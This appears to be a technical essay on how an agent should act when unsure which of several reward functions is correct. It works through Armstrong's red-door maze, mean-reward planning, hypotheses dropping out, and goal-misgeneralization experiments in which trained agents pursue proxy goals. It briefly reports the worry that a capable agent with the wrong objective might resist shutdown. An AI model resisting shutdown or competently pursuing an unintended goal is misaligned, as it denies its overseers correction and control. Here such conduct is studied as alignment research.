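# Acting under a Bayesian mixture of candidate reward functions, and how the best policy changes as hypotheses drop out

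## An agent with several candidate reward functions

In reinforcement learning, designers train an agent by giving it numerical rewards for what it does, and the reward function is the rule that sets those rewards. An agent can know its surroundings well and still be unsure which reward function it should maximise, because several may fit the rewards it received in training. It can assign each candidate a probability and maximise expected reward over all of them. The best course of action can then change over time, because evidence may rule out a candidate or the agent may no longer be able to affect the reward under it.

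In *If I were a well-intentioned AI... II*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2020) describes an agent trained to find its way through a maze to a red door. The door was the only red object in the maze, and each episode (one run from start to finish) ended when the agent reached it. The agent now faces a new maze, where the only door is blue and the only red object is a window. Armstrong writes as a well-meaning AI trying to work out what its designers wanted and what it should do.

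In training, the agent may have been rewarded for reaching a red door, any door, or any red object. Episodes always ended at the door, so the agent never learned whether a second turn beside it would earn more reward. Each of these three candidates therefore has a variant that gives the reward again on every turn the agent spends next to the object. Armstrong considers these variants less likely than the one-off rewards but gives no argument for this. He also grants that his six candidates are only the most obvious ones, so the right reward function may not be among them.

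If every reward is 1, the six reward hypotheses compare as follows.

| Reward hypothesis | Reaching the red door in training | First turn at the blue door | Each later turn at the blue door | First turn at the red window | Each later turn at the red window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red door, once | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any door, once | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any red object, once | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
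| Red door, each turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any door, each turn | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Any red object, each turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every candidate reward function has the same entry in the training column, and the agent has no data from the other four columns. More practice on the old mazes would only repeat the data in the first column, so it would not help the agent tell the candidates apart.

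Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, has long faced a version of this difficulty. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) draws the comparison using a distinction from Amin and Singh. Some reward functions can't be told apart by behaviour in any environment because one is a rescaled copy of the other. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the best policy unchanged. Others call for the same behaviour in every situation observed so far but different behaviour elsewhere. The door and red-object rewards belong to this second group, so a suitable new maze could distinguish them.

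### States, policies and returns

A state describes the situation at one moment. In the maze, it has to include the agent's position and which objects the agent has already visited, since a one-off reward depends on whether this is the first visit. An action is what the agent does in one turn, such as a step to the left. The history is the sequence of states and actions so far, along with anything else the agent has observed. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does after every possible history. "Go to the door and stay there" is a policy, and so is "go to the door, and if the episode continues, go to the window".

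A reward function takes a state, an action and the state that follows, and assigns a number to that step. The return of a policy is the total of these numbers over time, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, write the expected return of a policy π under a reward function R, leaving aside their symbol for the particular maze, as

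V^R(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … ]

where s and a stand for states and actions, γ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1, and E averages over anything left to chance. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two turns from now counts as 0.81. A reward of 1 on every turn from now on, for ever, counts as 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The gap between a one-off and an each-turn reward can thus be large even though the two were identical throughout training.

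The same policy has a different return under each reward hypothesis, which helps us describe more precisely what went wrong in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a maze non-distinguishing for a true goal and a rival "proxy" goal if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. Armstrong's training mazes are non-distinguishing for any two of his six hypotheses. Taking the shortest path to the red door is the best policy under all six, so an agent could perform perfectly in training without anyone, including the agent, learning which goal it was pursuing.

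### Updating on evidence

The probability that an agent gives to a reward hypothesis is its credence in it, and the hypotheses together with their credences form a mixture. The credence before a given piece of evidence is the prior, and the credence after it is the posterior. Bayes' rule gets from one to the other. The agent multiplies each prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, and divides by the sum of all these products so that the posteriors add up to 1:

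P(R | evidence) = P(evidence | R) × P(R) ÷ Σ P(evidence | R′) × P(R′)

where the sum in the divisor runs over every hypothesis R′ in the mixture.

Suppose the agent considers only two hypotheses, "any door, once" with a prior of 0.6 and "any red object, once" with a prior of 0.4. It then finds a training log in which the designers call the mazes "exit drills". Suppose they would use that name with probability 0.5 if they cared about doors and 0.1 if they cared about red objects. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.30 and 0.04, so the posteriors are 0.30/0.34, or about 0.88, for the door and about 0.12 for the red object.

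Suppose the evidence is instead one more training episode, in which the agent reaches the red door and receives 1. That outcome was certain under both hypotheses, so both likelihoods are 1 and the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4, even after a million such episodes. The relative credences of the six hypotheses are therefore the same at the end of Armstrong's training as at the start, and any preference for one-off over each-turn rewards comes from the prior alone. But if the agent had reached a red window just once in training and received nothing, both red-object hypotheses would have likelihood 0 and therefore posterior 0.

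Bayesian treatments of reinforcement learning more often address uncertainty about the environment, such as where corridors lead or what an action will do. Leike (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the usual form. Each candidate environment has a prior weight, the weighted sum of the candidates is the mixture, and the agent follows the policy with the highest value in that mixture. (AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent, is the case in which an environment's weight halves with every extra bit in its shortest description.) The agent receives rewards at each step along with its other observations, so it can test its hypotheses through ordinary experience, for example by walking into a wall where it expected a corridor.

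With a complete map, Armstrong's agent would know how many steps lead to the blue door but not what arriving there is worth, and it may not find out by going there. Vlad Mikulik points out in *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019) that in standard training the policy picks each action without access to the reward, which the training procedure uses only between actions, to adjust the policy. Once the designers freeze the policy and move the agent somewhere new, nobody needs to compute a reward. The post *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* covers the general case, in which an agent may know everything observable about how its environment works and still not know its reward. This problem is not learnable without some assumptions about the reward function. The agent's uncertainty about the environment tends to shrink as it moves around, but its uncertainty about the reward can last for its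 whole lifetime unless something it observes depends on the reward.

### Trained agents that followed the wrong goal

Armstrong credits his maze to an earlier post, and the closest match is one that Mikulik describes in *Utility ≠ Reward*. There the designers reward an agent for reaching the exit door, which is always red. They then freeze its policy and test it in mazes with blue exit doors and red objects scattered about. The agent might still find the exits, it might walk into walls, or it might go reliably and efficiently to the red objects. The last two outcomes illustrate a distinction that Mikulik (2019) had drawn a few days earlier in *2-D Robustness*, between agents whose capabilities fail to carry over to new surroundings and agents whose capabilities carry over but whose objective does not. He thought the second kind of failure more dangerous, since a capable agent with the wrong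 objective might, for example, resist attempts to shut it down. Mikulik's example specifies that the designers wanted the agent to reach doors. Armstrong's agent doesn't have this information, so Armstrong asks what it would be rational for the agent to do, whereas Mikulik asks how training goes wrong.

Langosco and colleagues produced the second kind of failure in real networks and called it goal misgeneralization, a term they got from Rohin Shah. In their experiment nearest to Armstrong's story, they trained an agent from screen images to reach a randomly placed yellow diagonal line in computer-generated mazes. They then put it in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so it had to choose between the colour of its old goal and the shape. It went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the only way to the gem ran through the red line). If the designers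 had wanted lines, the agent was competently doing the wrong thing, even though all the rewards in training had been correct. The same happened in CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin had always been at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end.

More varied training helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent learns the intended goal. In CoinRun, placing coins randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could handle coins anywhere. However, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the share of distinguishing levels in training is no larger than the shortfall in return tolerated in training (on a scale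 from 0 to 1), some policy will count as good enough in training and still pursue the proxy goal perfectly afterwards. With a tolerance of 0.01, one distinguishing maze in two hundred would leave that possibility open. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, and how often training produces one depends on which goals are easy for a network to learn.

That depends on the colours used and even on the random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the yellow-line maze in a simpler form and trained over 1,000 agents. With a red line against a yellow gem, most agents chose the gem, as before. With a green line, many chose the line, while others, trained identically except for the random seed, still chose the gem. This is largely because of how images are stored. Yellow is a mixture of the red and green colour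 channels, and an agent can learn to detect its goal through either, so an apparent preference for colour over shape, or the reverse, was often an arbitrary choice of channel.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes, most of them on two goals in succession, and tested each on 276 pairs of objects. In their mazes, shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, the opposite of the original result. They also found that a goal from the first stage of training continued to influence behaviour after the second. Which goal a network pursues after training can therefore depend on a random seed or the order of the training stages, neither of which has anything to do with what the designers intended.

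None of this shows that such a network holds a list of candidate reward functions with a credence for each. Langosco and colleagues define a prior and a posterior over reward functions, but these belong to an outside observer inferring the agent's goal from its movements. Their CoinRun agent did not have even one consistent goal. It had a "critic", which estimates how good a situation is, and an "actor", which chooses the moves. The critic gave its highest values to the spot just before the end wall. When the experimenters made the wall passable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got there. An agent maximising expected return by the critic's estimates would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Brown and Young's agents were more consistent, since one score per object could predict the preferred object in about 90% of pairs not used for fitting, but the researchers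 fitted those scores themselves.

Armstrong's agent is an idealisation by comparison. It holds an explicit mixture of reward functions and uses it to choose its policy, so its best policy can be calculated. The result applies to a trained network only as far as the network behaves like such an agent. In the new maze, the agent has to decide whether to go first to the blue door or to the red window. If the episode has not ended after it has visited both, it must also decide where to spend the remaining turns.

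## Maximising the probability-weighted sum

To choose a route through the new maze, an agent that maximises expected reward multiplies each route's return under each hypothesis by the agent's credence in that hypothesis, adds up the products for each route and picks the route with the highest total. If it will learn nothing more about the reward, it can get the same answer by averaging the reward functions, weighted by credence, and planning for that average as if it were the only reward function.

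### The mean reward function

Let R₁, R₂ and so on be the reward hypotheses, and p₁, p₂ and so on the agent's credences in them. The mean reward function R̄ gives each step the sum of the hypotheses' rewards for that step, each multiplied by its credence:

R̄(s, a, s′) = Σᵢ pᵢ Rᵢ(s, a, s′)

Write Vᵢ(π) for the expected return of policy π under Rᵢ, and P(h | π) for the probability that π leads to the history h. In an episode with a fixed number of turns, the expected return over the whole mixture is

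Σᵢ pᵢ Vᵢ(π)

= Σᵢ pᵢ Σₕ P(h | π) Σₜ γᵗ Rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

= Σₕ P(h | π) Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ pᵢ Rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

= Σₕ P(h | π) Σₜ γᵗ R̄(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The second line expresses each expected return as an average over histories. The third line changes the order of summation. The fourth replaces the inner sum with R̄, which gives the expected return of π under R̄. This holds for every policy, so a policy that is best for the mean reward function is also best for the mixture.

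If an agent with the earlier mixture of "any door, once" at 0.6 and "any red object, once" at 0.4 reaches the door on its first turn and the window two turns later, its return is 1 under the first hypothesis and 0.81 under the second. Its expected return is therefore 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.924. The mean reward function assigns 0.6 to the door and 0.4 to the window, which gives the same return, 0.6 + 0.81 × 0.4 = 0.924.

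Changing the order of the sums requires pᵢ to be the same number in every history, so the agent's credences must stay fixed. It also requires P(h | π) to be the same under every hypothesis, so the environment must behave the same way whichever reward function is right. This would fail if, for example, a window were more likely to be locked when the designers cared only about doors. For an agent that sees everything that happens and updates by Bayes' rule, these two assumptions are equivalent, because an observation can shift its credences only if it is more probable under one hypothesis than under another. Finally, adding up the pᵢRᵢ makes sense only if the rewards share a scale, so that a reward of 1 is worth the same under every hypothesis.

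*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) shows that a learner uncertain about the reward function can maximise its expected return by planning for the mean reward. The learner watches an expert, forms a posterior over the reward functions the expert might be pursuing, and then needs a policy of its own. The proof uses the fact that a policy's return is linear in the rewards. In a finite environment, the return equals w · R, where R lists the reward of each state and w lists the expected discounted number of steps the policy spends in each state. The policy determines w but doesn't affect R, so averaging over hypotheses replaces R with its mean. The learner can therefore solve one ordinary planning problem instead of testing every policy against the whole posterior. Ramachandran and Amir estimate the mean by averaging many reward functions drawn from the posterior.

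They state their theorem in terms of loss, meaning how far a policy falls short of the best policy for the true reward function. They combine the losses from each starting state into one number with a p-norm, and claim that the policy for the mean reward function minimises the expected result for every p. This holds when the losses are added up (p = 1) or when there is only one starting state, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely and there are two starting rooms. In the first room, action a loses 1 under R₁ and nothing under R₂, while action b loses nothing under R₁ and 1.1 under R₂. In the second room, the best action for the mean reward function loses nothing under R₁ and 1 under R₂. The mean reward function favours a in the first room, with an average loss of 0.5 against 0.55. But if only the larger of the two rooms' losses counts (p = ∞), a gives a loss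 of 1 under both hypotheses, whereas b gives 0 under R₁ and 1.1 under R₂, an average of 0.55, so b is better. This problem doesn't arise for an agent that, like Armstrong's, starts from one known position and maximises expected return.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) extends the result from finite environments to continuous ones, where changing the order of the sums takes more justification. The proof uses Fubini's theorem to swap the average over reward functions with the average over histories, and the bounded convergence theorem to move the average inside an infinite sum. It assumes that rewards are bounded and that either the discount factor is below 1 or rewards stop after a fixed number of turns. It also assumes that the reward function and the history are independent once the policy is fixed, meaning that the environment behaves identically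 under every hypothesis.

Schwarzer and colleagues need the theorem because their system learns to estimate the mean reward function. They train a neural network on examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind it, and penalise the square of its prediction error. Because the mean minimises expected squared error, the output approaches the posterior mean reward function with enough data and a suitable network, although the network never receives a list of hypotheses or credences. In one simulated robot task, the network saw only gestures towards the place where an object should go. A policy trained on the rewards it inferred closed about 82% of the initial distance to the goal, compared with 90% for a policy trained on the true rewards. Policies did worse when the training data did not cover all the situations they might explore, because the inferred rewards sometimes had false peaks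 there that a policy could exploit.

### Probabilities as weights

In the formula for R̄, a credence of 0.5 has the same effect as a weight of 0.5. Suppose one agent is certain that its designers care equally about the door and the window, so it gives each a weight of 0.5. Another agent is certain that they care about only one of the two, and gives each possibility a credence of 0.5. Both agents have the same mean reward function, so they have the same best policies if neither will learn anything more about the reward.

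Many other mixtures have the same mean. Let D be a reward function that gives 1 for visiting the door, and W one that gives 1 for visiting the window. The four mixtures below all have a mean reward of 0.5 for the door and 0.5 for the window. The last column shows the reward the agent could expect from a single visit if it first learned which hypothesis was right.

| Hypotheses and credences | Expected reward, not told | Expected reward, told first |
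|---|---|---|
| D (0.5), W (0.5) | 0.5 | 1 |
| ½D + ½W (1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D (0.25), W (0.25), ½D + ½W (0.5) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1.5D − 0.5W (0.5), 1.5W − 0.5D (0.5) | 0.5 | 1.5 |

In the last mixture, the designers care about one object and would rather the agent stayed away from the other. If no further evidence about the reward can reach these agents, an observer can't tell from their choices which mixture each one holds. But evidence about the designers' intentions would be very useful to the fourth agent and useless to the second. The mean reward function is enough for the agent to choose a policy now, but it doesn't show what the agent would do if it learned more.

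The mean may also differ from every reward function the agent considers possible. In the first mixture, the agent is certain that its designers would not give half a point for each object, but its best option is to plan as if they would. The scale of the rewards matters too, since doubling all the rewards of one hypothesis has the same effect on the best policy as doubling its credence relative to the others.

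### Following the most probable hypothesis

A simpler rule is to plan as if the hypothesis with the highest credence, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, were certain. In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim (2011) use this estimate to choose among the many reward functions that could explain the same behaviour, and show that most earlier inverse reinforcement learning algorithms fit into this framework. Ramachandran and Amir had already proved that one of the first such algorithms, by Ng and Russell, is equivalent to MAP estimation under a particular prior when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known. But Ramachandran and Amir thought the posterior mean was more representative, because a posterior over reward functions typically has several separate peaks.

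Maximising the mean reward function can lead to a different action from following the most probable hypothesis. Suppose the agent has time to reach either the blue door or the red window but not both, and that the door is the only way out of the maze. It gives credence 0.4 to the hypothesis that the goal is "any red object", 0.3 to "any door" and 0.3 to "any way out", with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. An agent following the most probable hypothesis goes to the window, for an expected reward of 0.4. An agent maximising the mean reward function goes to the door, for an expected reward of 0.6, because the door earns the reward under both of the other hypotheses.

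The same case shows that the most-probable-hypothesis rule depends on how the agent divides up its hypotheses. In this maze, "any door" and "any way out" give the same reward for everything the agent could do, so the agent could list them as one hypothesis with a credence of 0.6. The rule would then send it to the door, even though it expects the same rewards as before. Merging or splitting hypotheses in this way doesn't change the mean reward function.

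The policy that maximises the weighted sum can also differ from the best policy under the most probable hypothesis when a compromise is available. *When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a robot that gives 50.1% credence to a reward of 1 for each turn on a left-hand square and 49.9% to a reward of 1 for each turn on a right-hand square. It can also go to a third square, which gives 0.7 a turn under the first hypothesis and 0.5 under the second. If the robot followed only the most probable hypothesis, it would stay on the left-hand square and expect 0.501 a turn. Maximising the weighted sum sends it to the third square, where it expects about 0.600 a turn, even though neither hypothesis ranks that square first.

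With two hypotheses, the rules do agree if the agent's maximum return is G under each, and every unit it earns under one reduces what it can earn under the other by at least a unit. If it earns x under the first and y under the second, then x + y ≤ G. Its expected return p₁x + p₂y is therefore at most G times the larger credence, and it reaches that limit by maximising its return under the likelier hypothesis.

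Armstrong attributes the agreement to the two reward functions being mutually exclusive, which he defines as one always being zero when the other is not. This definition alone is too weak to guarantee agreement. In the new maze, "any door, once" and "any red object, once" satisfy it, yet an agent with enough time can visit both the door and the window. If the door hypothesis is more probable, both rules may send the agent to the door first. The agent then has a reason to go on to the window only if it is maximising the mean reward function rather than following the most probable hypothesis. The two rules coincide only if time spent pursuing one reward reduces the time available for the other.

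### The left-or-right robot

Armstrong's basic example meets the stronger condition. A robot starts on the middle of three squares in a row, and each turn it can move one square or stay where it is. The reward function U_L gives 1 for every turn on the left square, and U_R gives 1 for every turn on the right square. The robot assigns 50.1% credence to U_L and 49.9% to U_R, and it cannot learn more. With a discount factor of 0.9, three of its policies compare as follows.

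| Policy | Return under U_L | Return under U_R | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left and stay | 10 | 0 | 5.01 |
| Go right and stay | 0 | 10 | 4.99 |
| Go back and forth, starting on the left | 2.91 | 2.36 | 2.63 |

The best policy is to go left and stay there for ever. If the two credences were swapped, the robot would do the same on the right. A change of 0.2 percentage points can therefore reverse everything the robot does, but choosing the wrong side lowers its expected return by only 0.02. Staying on one side doesn't mean that the robot is confident about which hypothesis is true. Going back and forth would lower its expected return by nearly half, though it may seem fairer given such an even split, because the robot would spend every other turn on the middle square, which gives no reward under either hypothesis.

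Armstrong presents this as an apparent case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. The robot maximises one candidate and ignores another that is almost as likely to be right. He argues that even someone who cared only about U_R would have approved of this in advance.

Suppose nobody knows the credences yet. The robot will be unsure between U_R and one mutually exclusive alternative, and U_R has an even chance of turning out to be the more probable. If the robot follows the likelier hypothesis, such a person has an even chance of a return of 10 or nothing, an average of 5. Going back and forth averages 2.63, so the person should want the robot to commit to the likelier hypothesis. If the credences then turn out to favour the alternative, U_L, the same person would object, because the robot will earn nothing under U_R, whereas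 going back and forth would have earned 2.36.

This is a good argument against going back and forth, but not for preferring the likelier hypothesis. As Armstrong points out, the person could expect to do just as well if the robot always followed the less likely hypothesis, or picked one at random. Following the likelier one is better only if the credences are informative. If they are well calibrated, hypotheses with a credence of 50.1% turn out to be right 50.1% of the time. If U_R is the right reward function, there is then a 50.1% chance that the robot favours it, and the person can expect 5.01. With credences of 80% and 20%, the person could expect 8, while a coin toss would still give 5.

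The argument also depends on U_R having an even chance of being the favoured hypothesis. If that chance is q, following the favourite gives the person an average of 10q, which is worse than a coin toss when q is below 0.5 and worse than going back and forth when q is below about 0.25. Armstrong considers such a bias typical of the cases people worry about, because the ideal reward function is probably complicated and a learning process that penalises complexity will give it less credence than simpler alternatives. He also shows that the robot would keep returning to both sides if each further turn on a square were worth slightly less than the last.

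A rule can be a reasonable bet for both sides in advance and still turn out badly for one of them. In another of Armstrong's variants, one square gives 1.5 a turn under U_L and −0.1 under U_R, and another square reverses these figures. The robot with 50.1% credence in U_L goes to the first square and expects about 0.70 a turn. Someone who cared only about U_R would also have agreed to the rule in advance, since an even chance of 1.5 or −0.1 averages 0.7. But if U_R is the right reward function, the robot does worse than if it had never moved, and the advance agreement doesn't help its designers.

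### When the agent can still learn

Suppose the robot can find out which reward function is right by spending one turn reading a note on the middle square. If it reads the note and then goes to the correct side, its return is 0.9 × 10 = 9 under either hypothesis, compared with an expected 5.01 for going left immediately. But the mean reward function gives nothing for a turn on the middle square, so a robot that plans for its current mean has no reason to read the note and goes left.

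Even if the robot worked out a new mean and a new plan every turn, each plan would still assume that its credences were final. The robot would use any evidence it came across, but it would never give up a turn to improve those credences. Rohin Shah, commenting on Armstrong's post, wrote that when an agent can gather information about the true reward function, it is almost always worse to optimise either the most likely or the expected reward as a proxy, and Armstrong agreed. Van Roy (2025), in his lecture notes *Reward Learning*, makes a similar point with the story of King Midas, who wishes that everything he touches would turn to gold. A genie that knew it was unsure what the king wanted could have asked whether he meant food too.

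The proof assumes that every history has the same probability under every hypothesis. The note breaks this assumption because its message depends on which hypothesis is right. A modified form of the theorem still holds if the agent averages the rewards in each history using the credences it would have after that history. The mean reward then depends on the history as well as on the state and action. It is 1 for a turn on the left in histories where the note reads "left", and 0 for the same turn where the note reads "right". An agent that maximises this mean will read the note, because its plan includes what it would do after reading either message.

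Vanessa Kosoy uses this construction in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* and notes that every policy has the same expected return under the history-dependent mean as under the true reward, even if the agent never observes that reward. However, she adds that the new reward function is more complicated than the original, so a general-purpose learning algorithm may need much more computation to maximise it.

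The replacement changes the agent's regret, which is the gap between its expected return and that of a reference agent that knows the truth from the start. In the original example without the note, a reference agent that knew the right reward function would get a return of 10 and the robot can expect 5.01, so the robot's regret is 4.99. After the replacement, the reference agent knows how the environment works but still has to use the mean reward, as if it did not know which hypothesis was right. It also goes left and expects 5.01, so the robot's regret is zero even though the robot does no better than before. Kosoy measures regret against the true reward so that it includes the return the agent loses by not knowing which reward function is right.

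## How a hypothesis stops mattering

Armstrong's agent sets aside both red-door hypotheses as soon as it sees that the new maze contains no red door. It has no evidence that they are false, but it will earn nothing under either of them whatever it does, so they don't affect its choice between the door and the window.

### The irrelevance criterion

Suppose the agent has reached a history h. Let pᵢ(h) be its credence in hypothesis Rᵢ at that point, and let Vᵢ(π | h) be the return it can still expect under Rᵢ if it follows policy π from then on. It should choose the policy with the highest value of

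Σᵢ pᵢ(h) Vᵢ(π | h)

The sum omits rewards from earlier turns because later choices can't change them, at least when the agent can't influence its future beliefs about the reward. The policy π can specify how to respond to future evidence, so the formula also covers an agent that expects to learn more.

Suppose some hypothesis Rⱼ gives every available policy the same remaining return, c. It then adds pⱼ(h) × c to every policy's total, which doesn't change how the policies rank. The agent can therefore delete Rⱼ from the sum without affecting its choice, however probable Rⱼ is.

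A hypothesis that gives every policy the same return doesn't affect which policy is best, even if that return isn't zero. Imagine an agent with credence 0.9 in a reward of 1 for every turn spent anywhere in the maze and credence 0.1 in "any door, once". If the episode never ends, the first hypothesis gives a discounted return of 10 under every policy, which adds 9 to every total. The agent should therefore go to the door, even though it considers the door hypothesis unlikely. If reaching the door ended the episode, the agent should stay away, because going straight to a door one step away would give an expected return of 1, against 9 for never reaching it.

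A hypothesis can also be nearly irrelevant. It can change the comparison between two policies by at most its credence multiplied by the gap between its highest and lowest remaining returns. If one policy leads all the others by more than that amount on the other hypotheses, the agent can ignore this hypothesis without changing its choice.

In a similar argument from moral philosophy, *Rejecting ethical deflationism* (Ross, 2006) argues that someone deciding which ethical theory to act on should consider each theory's probability and its "disparity", the gap between the value of the best option and the average value of the others. A theory on which no action is better than any other has no disparity, so Ross would reject it as a basis for action however probable it is.

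The criterion requires finite returns. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord describe a man who could save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99% sure of utilitarianism, but he gives 1% credence to a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong, which makes the expected value of lying minus infinity. If he also gives some credence to a theory on which failing to save the lives is infinitely wrong, both options have an expected value of minus infinity and he can't compare them. Similarly, without discounting, a hypothesis that gave a reward of 1 every turn forever under every policy would add infinity to every total, and the agent could no longer subtract it. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 10.

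### Refuted, satisfied and out of reach

A hypothesis can drop out of the maze problem because evidence refutes it, because no reward remains under it, or because the agent can't reach the reward. To compare these cases, suppose the agent has these illustrative initial credences: red door once 0.32, any door once 0.30, any red object once 0.20, red door each turn 0.08, any door each turn 0.04, and any red object each turn 0.06. The agent starts between the blue door and the red window, one step from each.

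The agent goes to the blue door first. There it finds a record of an extra training run in which it reached a red window and received no reward. This refutes both red-object hypotheses. The other four hypotheses had a combined credence of 0.74, so the agent divides each of their credences by 0.74 to make them sum to 1.

| Reward hypothesis | Status | Credence | Remaining return | Can it matter again? |
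|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red door, once | Out of reach | 0.43 | 0 under every policy | Yes, if a red door appears |
| Red door, each turn | Out of reach | 0.11 | 0 under every policy | Yes, if a red door appears |
| Any door, once | Satisfied | 0.41 | 0 under every policy | Only if the agent can earn the reward again, as in a new episode |
| Any red object, once | Refuted | 0 | 0 to 0.9, depending on the policy | No |
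| Any red object, each turn | Refuted | 0 | 0 to 9, depending on the policy | No |
| Any door, each turn | Relevant | 0.05 | 0 to 10, depending on the policy | It matters now |

The only hypothesis that still matters is "any door, each turn", which has a credence of about 5%. That is enough to keep the agent at the door, because staying there would earn 10 if the hypothesis is right and lose no reward under the alternatives.

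Some policies would still earn more than others under the refuted hypotheses, but the agent gives those returns zero weight. The satisfied and out-of-reach hypotheses keep their credences, but no policy can earn any more reward under them. If the designers now installed a red door, the two red-door hypotheses, with a combined credence of 0.54, would give the agent a strong reason to go to it.

A refuted hypothesis can't recover in this way, because under Bayes' rule a credence of zero stays at zero whatever the new evidence. MacAskill and colleagues describe a credence of zero as certainty that one could never gain evidence that would raise it.

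That is a lot to conclude from one training record. If the reward signal failed once in a thousand runs, the likelihood of receiving nothing at the red window would be 0.001 under the red-object hypotheses instead of 0, and their combined credence would fall from 0.26 to about 0.00035. The agent would ignore them for most purposes, but later evidence that was a thousand times more likely under these hypotheses than under the others would return their combined credence to 0.26.

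Whether a hypothesis is out of reach depends on what the agent considers possible. If the agent thinks a red door might appear later, going to any red door that appears has a higher expected return under the red-door hypotheses than ignoring it. These hypotheses would then never have met the criterion, although they might have had little effect on the agent's first few steps.

### Incorrect or already accomplished

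Armstrong writes that once the agent has visited both the door and the window without the episode ending, the one-off rewards are irrelevant because "either they are incorrect, or they have already been accomplished". This is true of "any door, once" and "any red object, once", but not of "red door, once", which may be correct even though the agent has not accomplished it in this maze. Armstrong had already set that hypothesis aside because the maze has no red door.

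The agent can't tell whether "any door, once" is incorrect or accomplished, but it doesn't need to. The hypothesis has a remaining return of 0, so it adds nothing to any policy's total whether its credence is 0.30 or 0. The only complication is that learning it was incorrect would raise the credences of the other hypotheses, which might conceivably change their relative weight.

Often it doesn't. Let S be the set of hypotheses that survive some piece of evidence, and suppose that the evidence has the same likelihood, ℓ, under each of them. For every hypothesis in S, Bayes' rule gives the new credence

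pᵢ′ = ℓ pᵢ ÷ Σ ℓ pⱼ = pᵢ ÷ Σ pⱼ = k pᵢ

where the sums run over S and k is 1 divided by the survivors' combined credence before the evidence. The expected remaining return of a policy π changes as follows:

before the evidence: Σ pᵢ Vᵢ(π) + a constant

after the evidence: k Σ pᵢ Vᵢ(π)

The refuted hypotheses added the same amount to every policy's total because they were already irrelevant. Removing that constant doesn't change how the policies rank, and neither does multiplying all their totals by the same positive number. The agent should therefore act the same way whether or not it learns that the one-off hypothesis was wrong.

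For example, the hypotheses other than "any door, once" have a combined credence of 0.70, so if the agent learns that "any door, once" is wrong, it multiplies its credence in each of the others by k = 1/0.70, or about 1.43. Its credence in "any door, each turn" rises from 0.04 to 0.057, and in "any red object, each turn" from 0.06 to 0.086. The ratio between the two is still two to three. But the differences in expected return between policies grow by the factor k, so it is worth giving up more reward to find out which of the remaining hypotheses is right.

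The proof also assumes that the agent learns nothing new about the maze itself, because new information about the maze could change the returns. It applies only when the refuted hypotheses were already irrelevant, so it doesn't cover the earlier example, where the training record refuted the red-object hypotheses before the agent had been to the window and so removed its reason to go there.

The ranking can also change when the evidence favours some of the remaining hypotheses over others. Suppose the agent has visited both objects, is now at the window and finds a note in which its designers tell it to stand guard. People post guards at doors more often than at windows. Say the designers would write this note with probability 0.6 if they wanted the agent to stay by a door, 0.2 if they wanted it to stay by a red object and 0 if a single visit was enough.

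| Reward hypothesis | Credence before the note | Likelihood of the note | Credence after the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three one-off hypotheses together | 0.82 | 0 | 0 |
| Red door, each turn | 0.08 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| Any door, each turn | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.29 |
| Any red object, each turn | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.14 |

Before reading the note, the agent expected 0.06 × 10 = 0.60 from staying at the window and 0.04 × 9 = 0.36 from going back to the door, which takes two turns. After reading it, the agent expected about 1.43 from staying and 2.57 from going back, so it should leave. The note refuted only hypotheses that were already irrelevant, but it also tripled the door's probability relative to the window's.

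Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, study when it is safe to cross out the possibilities that a message excludes and rescale the probabilities of the rest. This gives the right credences only if the message was equally likely under every surviving possibility, a condition called "coarsening at random". In one of their examples, the three-prisoners puzzle, two of three prisoners, a, b and c, will be executed, and a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die. The jailer names b. If a is the survivor, the jailer could have named either b or c, but if c is the survivor, he had to name b. So if he chooses at random when he has a choice, a's chance of survival is still one third and c's is now two thirds, whereas crossing out "b survives" would give them even chances. Grünwald and Halpern show that no way of choosing between the names would make crossing out correct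 for both of the jailer's possible answers.

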